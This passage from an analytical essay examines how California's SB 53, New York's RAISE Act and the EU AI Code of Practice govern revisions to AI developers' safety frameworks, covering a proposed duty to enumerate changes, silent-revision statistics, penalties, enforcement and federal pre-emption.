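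| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days |
| Who receives the new text | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary "as necessary" | The public, with redactions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

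### A reason without a list

A developer's justification for a change doesn't have to reveal much. Anthropic revised its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it maintains for these rules, on 2 March 2026. It wrote in the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, that it had revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments".

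That sentence gives a reason, so if Anthropic published it with the March text, it probably satisfied California's rule and perhaps Europe's. But a reader can't tell from it whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous to reach each tier. Comparing the March text with the earlier versions would settle the question, but Anthropic had withdrawn those versions by the time Zhu looked for them.

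Zhu proposes a duty to enumerate, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stricter or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For the March revision, this could be a table with a row for each tier, giving the old wording, the new wording and whether the change made the framework stricter.

Zhu says that a redline would satisfy this duty automatically. That doesn't quite fit the proposal, because a redline doesn't state whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. Zhu also warns that a developer could comply in form alone by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. A redline and a short list of the material changes would solve both problems.

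### Objections to a duty to enumerate

There is a good case for laws that let developers choose their methods and hold them to what they publish, because a legislature can't easily keep up. If California had required particular tests in 2025, companies might still be running tests that their models had outgrown, as Astra did with ExploitBench. But this is an argument against prescribing what a framework contains, which Zhu's proposal wouldn't do. A developer could still make any change, as long as it described the change.

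The work involved also seems modest. Software can produce a redline in minutes, and the people revising a framework already have both texts. Deciding whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework takes some judgement, but this was one of the more reliable parts of Zhu's coding.

Legal risk is a more serious problem. A company that labels one of its promises "weakened" helps critics and anyone who later sues it. Its lawyers may advise it to promise less so that it has fewer weakened promises to list later. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a wrong label could also violate the law, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

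A requirement to list changes would also apply only to the document that the law treats as the company's framework. Anthropic could list every change to its compliance framework without mentioning its Responsible Scaling Policy. It already voluntarily publishes redlines for most revisions of that policy.

### Whether the existing duty made accounts more complete

Zhu compared revisions published before and after SB 53 took effect. By the strict count, 60% of material changes (92 of 153) were silent in the three earlier revisions that came with an account, and 67% (160 of 239) were silent in the five later ones. By the lenient count, the rate rose from 23% to 35%.

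These figures show no obvious improvement after the law, but they can't establish that it made things worse or had no effect. The rates for individual revisions overlap heavily, ranging from 56% to 75% before the law and from 48% to 86% after it. If each revision counts equally, the average rises from 63% to 68%. If three of the eight revisions were chosen at random as the earlier group, the average would rise at least that much about 29% of the time.

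The two groups also contain different companies, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so they have no earlier figure for comparison.

The comparison also leaves out revisions with redlines. Four of Anthropic's five redlines came after the law took effect, so including them would make the later period look better. That still wouldn't prove SB 53 was responsible, because Anthropic published its first redline in May 2025, before the law existed.

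### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one, so the safest response might be to promise very little. Zhu's figures give some early evidence, because six of the twelve traced revisions came before 2026 and six after.

Developers don't seem to have cut commitments faster once breaking them could cost money. Of the commitments they changed, 78% became weaker before the law (113 of 144) and 72% after it (117 of 162). The six earlier revisions added 52 commitments, and the six later ones added 121, or 64 without Meta's unusually large revision.

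However, the counts leave out any cuts companies made to their frameworks in the three months between California's enactment of SB 53 in September 2025 and the date it took effect. They also don't distinguish precise promises from vague ones. xAI replaced its numerical release limits with unpublished criteria six months after California made missing those limits punishable. That change fits the worry about penalties better than the totals do, although xAI was also rewriting the document around the European Code.

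Critics such as Gallagher raise the same worry when they complain that Anthropic puts its vaguer promises in the legal document, the compliance framework it published thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. If that document is Anthropic's framework for the purposes of SB 53, California can fine the company for breaking it but probably not for breaking the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so Anthropic couldn't safely claim to be following the voluntary policy while ignoring it.

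The change in Anthropic's promises about security audits partly supports the critics. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for independent checks of its threat models, sample-based audits of whether its controls worked, and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. In the July 2026 compliance framework, it says only that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is much vaguer, but it appears in a document that a regulator can enforce. California could penalise Anthropic for having no independent review, but the wording gives it little basis to object to a superficial one.

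Although narrower in some respects, the legal document has tiers for harmful manipulation and presumably for cyberattacks, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer even lists cyber operations for further investigation. A change in one document can also lead to a change in the other. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it revised the automated research threshold in July to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had made that threshold harder to meet. The redline of the voluntary policy is therefore a useful guide to changes in the legal document.

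A company might have two documents because it fears penalties, but it might also find it easier to write a new document than to rebuild an old policy around the legal requirements. California lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, and Europe also asks for risk tiers and forecasts of when models will reach the next tier. OpenAI also wrote a new document in May 2026. The two companies' next specific promises will be better evidence of their reasons. If those promises appear only in the voluntary documents, the critics' reading will look much stronger.

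### Who can enforce the rules

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendment also cut both of the state's maximum fines by 90%. One million dollars is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that either law covers. A missing justification would probably count as one violation, no matter how many promises the company had changed.

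xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 is the clearest candidate for a legal case about revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published justification for them. xAI had adapted the previous version to Californian law, so it evidently expected the law to apply. It seems to have missed the 30 July deadline for publishing a justification, unless Zhu overlooked one or xAI could persuade a court that removing its release limits wasn't "material". xAI may have sent the AI Office a changelog, but that wouldn't satisfy the Californian law.

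A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to resolve, because the attorney general would first have to show what the framework required. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rule might still be liable. Companies therefore have a good reason to clarify ambiguous promises, but also a reason to make them so loose that nobody could prove a breach.

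The EU can impose much larger fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrections and fine developers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, so a poor changelog isn't automatically a breach of the Act.

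The AI Office also plans to start gently. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice". If a developer sends a vague changelog, the first response will probably be a private conversation. This could still work well, because the office can keep the old versions and ask about each change. Zhu points out that the office already receives the information it needs to calculate every signatory's silent revision rate. It could publish those rates without revealing anything confidential.

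### Federal pre-emption

The federal government also opposes the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's complaint about "50 discordant" state standards is slightly weaker because New York copied California, so a company can use much the same framework and justification in both states.

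An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a successful challenge in court. SB 53 includes a clause under which it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

If both state laws were no longer in force, the Code would still require changelogs, but mainly for the AI Office. Some companies have written the thirty-day rule into their frameworks. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within that time, and Anthropic's compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications. Without the state laws, either company could drop its promise in its next revision without having to explain why to the American public.
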